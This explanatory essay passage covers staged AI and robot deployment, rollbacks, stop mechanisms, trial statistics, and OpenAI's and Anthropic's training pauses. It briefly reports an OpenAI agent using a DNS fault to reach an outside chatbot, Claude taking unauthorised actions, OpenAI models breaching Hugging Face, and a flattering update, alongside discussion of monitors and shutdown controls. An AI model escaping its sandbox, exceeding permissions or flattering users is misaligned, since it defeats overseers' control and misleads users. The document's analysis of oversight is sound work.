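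| Authority to stop the fleet | Lets one named person on each shift halt every robot | Someone is hurt, or a robot does something dangerous that nobody can explain |

For a software agent, the limits on where it works and what it does are mostly permissions. A new version might be allowed only to read a customer's files for a week before it is allowed to change them.

A rollback works only if the company has kept the old version, as OpenAI had with ChatGPT, and that version still runs with the current maps and data. A rollback removes the whole update, including any safety fixes in it. If a company ships faster routing and the braking fix together and then withdraws the update because of the routing, the late braking comes back. Releasing safety fixes separately avoids this.

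Stopping a system can take a long time even with good monitoring. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training exploited a fault in DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job.

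In November OpenAI described a central "Control Room" that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. If the Control Room fails, frontier models' output stops too. The 35 seconds don't include the time someone takes to decide to give the order, so OpenAI also stops a job automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet.

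Engineers also have to define a safe way for robots to stop, because stopping can itself be dangerous. A car that halts in a freeway lane or a forklift that freezes with its load raised may create a new hazard.

### A trial in the warehouse

Suppose the warehouse company wants to try new routing software on 20 of its 200 robots. Each robot runs 16 hours a day, so the trial accumulates 320 robot-hours a day. The company can then use the $3/n$ rule to calculate how long the trial must run without a failure to support a given limit on the failure rate.

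| Failure rate to rule out | Robot-hours without a failure | With 20 robots | With all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 hours | 6,000 | 19 days | 2 days |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 94 days | 9 days |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 2.6 years | 94 days |

The company chooses 1 in 2,000 because it is willing to wait 19 days but not 94. This trial can catch a disaster but could easily miss a moderate decline in safety. If the current software brakes late once in 100,000 robot-hours and the new software does so ten times as often, the new version has a 55 per cent chance ($e^{-0.6}$) of finishing the trial without braking late.

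Counting a more common event makes the trial more sensitive. Suppose robots with the current software pass too close to someone once every 500 hours, or about 12 times in 6,000 hours. If the company rolls back the new version at the twentieth close pass, it will wrongly reject an equally good version about 2 per cent of the time and catch a version that doubles the rate about 82 per cent of the time.

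With all 200 robots, the company could collect the same 6,000 hours in two days and should expect the same number of failures in those hours. The smaller trial is safer because people take time to notice a failure. If they need five days, 20 robots run another 1,600 hours before anyone notices, while the full fleet runs 16,000. If the software brakes late once in 2,000 hours, the 20 robots would have 0.8 further failures on average and the full fleet would have 8.

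The calculation changes if the new version is a safety fix. Over the 19 days, the 180 robots without it would have about a 42 per cent chance of braking late at least once. A company can reasonably shorten the trial for a narrow fix if it has passed its regression test.

### OpenAI's case for gradual deployment

OpenAI argues that releasing models gradually helps to make later ones safer, a principle it calls iterative deployment. The argument has four premises:

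1. AI improves through a series of steps, without one sudden jump. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes OpenAI as saying that it once expected a discontinuous moment when toy systems would become world-changing ones. It now sees the first artificial general intelligence as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.
2. Lessons from one system apply to the next. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts this with its early model GPT-2, which it at first withheld for fear of malicious use. It now considers that level of caution out of proportion to what such systems could do.
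3. Real use reveals risks that research and testing miss.
4. Developers turn what they learn into better safeguards for the next system.

The argument also depends on the failures along the way being small enough to recover from, a premise missing from this list.

The evidence is strongest for the claim that real use reveals new risks. About two years after opening its models to outside developers in 2020, OpenAI reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model that works on long tasks exposed failures that OpenAI's tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from those failures, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before letting some staff use the model again. It found that improving the model's results on those tests also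 made it behave more safely in real use, which is the purpose of a regression test.

The same case weakens the claim that lessons carry over from one system to the next, since OpenAI's tests were not ready for this model despite its experience with earlier ones. It also shows that a developer can learn a lot from a small internal trial, so it supports releasing to a few people first more than it supports releasing to everyone.

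Gradual deployment is hardest to defend when a harm can't be undone, because a rollback doesn't heal a crushed foot or recover a stolen model. Starting small reduces the expected harm, but it doesn't help if a single failure could be catastrophic. OpenAI accepts this for the most extreme risks. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches a "Critical" level of dangerous capability, whether or not the company plans to release it.

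Release can speed up capability as well as safety. Customers supply training data and money, and a successful product puts pressure on competitors. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that a leading company accelerates the whole field, but argues that it can also pull others towards safer practices. Amodei's evidence is that rival companies take more interest in a practice once recruits tell those companies that they chose Anthropic because of it. This may be true, but it doesn't show which effect is larger. A company could address the problem more directly by using the records of a new release for safety fixes at once and making capability work wait.

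Developers may also fail to act on what they learn, as OpenAI did when it overruled its testers' doubts about the flattering update. They can guard against this by not proceeding until they have acted on the lesson. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. But such a requirement does little if the people who want to proceed can waive it. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

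### OpenAI stops training

In the second half of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic delayed some capability work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from 18 August, gives as background the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models and early evidence that its unreleased model Astra might be "Critical" in hacking ability. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest model it planned to release, and it put its largest planned training run on hold.

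After the DNS incident, it stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October, while it looked for the cause and added blocks in two independent layers. This is a rare public example of a developer pausing capability work for a safety fix. The warehouse robots, by contrast, kept running the slow software until the fix arrived.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. To move to the next stage, a model has to pass a review of both its behaviour and its safeguards, as 日本時事新聞 explains. Before employees can use a model outside its sealed research environment, OpenAI replays records of earlier coding work to see how the new model behaves, because it will then be able to reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code. Before a public release,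 reviewers go back over the alerts from internal use, and outside organisations test the most capable models.

### Anthropic's four delays

Mills and Sabin (2026) report in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that Anthropic paused some training in the summer after Claude took unauthorised actions. The company had said it would not need to pause if it followed its safety rules. On 30 November, Amodei announced or confirmed four further delays.

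| What has to wait | Until when | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next model (the first and largest stage of training) | January, at least six weeks later than planned | To better protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment |
| General release of new frontier models | Anthropic's misuse filters improve | The filters were not good enough for more capable models |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | Anthropic had tested it further and strengthened its monitoring | To limit the model's use while that work continued |
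| Use of each new frontier model for capability research | 14 days after training | An experiment towards a speed limit on AI that improves AI |

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage on pretraining, which says that no incident prompted the delay. One reader asked whether Anthropic had finished a round of pretraining and was moving its computers to the next stage anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. Outsiders can't settle this from the announcement, although *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given evaluators from METR and two other organisations employee-like access.

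The delay of general release is tied most closely to safety because it lasts until the filters improve. The pretraining delay has a planned end, but Amodei says Anthropic may extend it if progress is unsatisfactory. The 14-day wait ends on a fixed day, whatever people have found by then. If people find half of all failures within 60 days, as in the earlier example about retaining records, they would find only 15 per cent within 14 days.

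Amodei would like the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, but Anthropic has not adopted that alone.

### How many days a pause buys

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues while pretraining is paused. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says the model behind the estimate probably understates the effect slightly.

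A waiting period has more effect because it applies to each new AI model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model to estimate when superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would arrive.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
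|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months, for 60 to 90 days | 3.5 to 5 months, for 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

The two sets of estimates are not independent, and Lifland describes the uncertainty as high. Both also assume that developers keep up the wait throughout a period of rapid progress. Gould and Bostock explain that even a repeated wait gains only months because researchers keep using the best model they already have, which is only slightly behind the new one.

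These figures measure how long a delay puts off a dangerous capability, but not what the developer does with the time. Putting off dangerous capabilities by three days is of little use in itself, but Anthropic's six-week delay could still be worthwhile if it uses the time to make the next model's weights much harder to steal.

Some critics think the delays are far too short. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calculates that a 14-day wait for each of six generations of models adds up to 84 days, and argues that a company that might destroy the world should stop even if its competitors don't. Lifland wants a pause in AI research followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and people would lose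 its benefits.

A developer can also withdraw a voluntary limit. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the company's 2026 release policy, points out that Anthropic no longer commits to holding back a potentially unsafe model if another company has released one first. Amodei now proposes a law that would let the government block a release or training run that poses an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports this power but expects disputes over how to use it, because nobody can yet measure these risks well.
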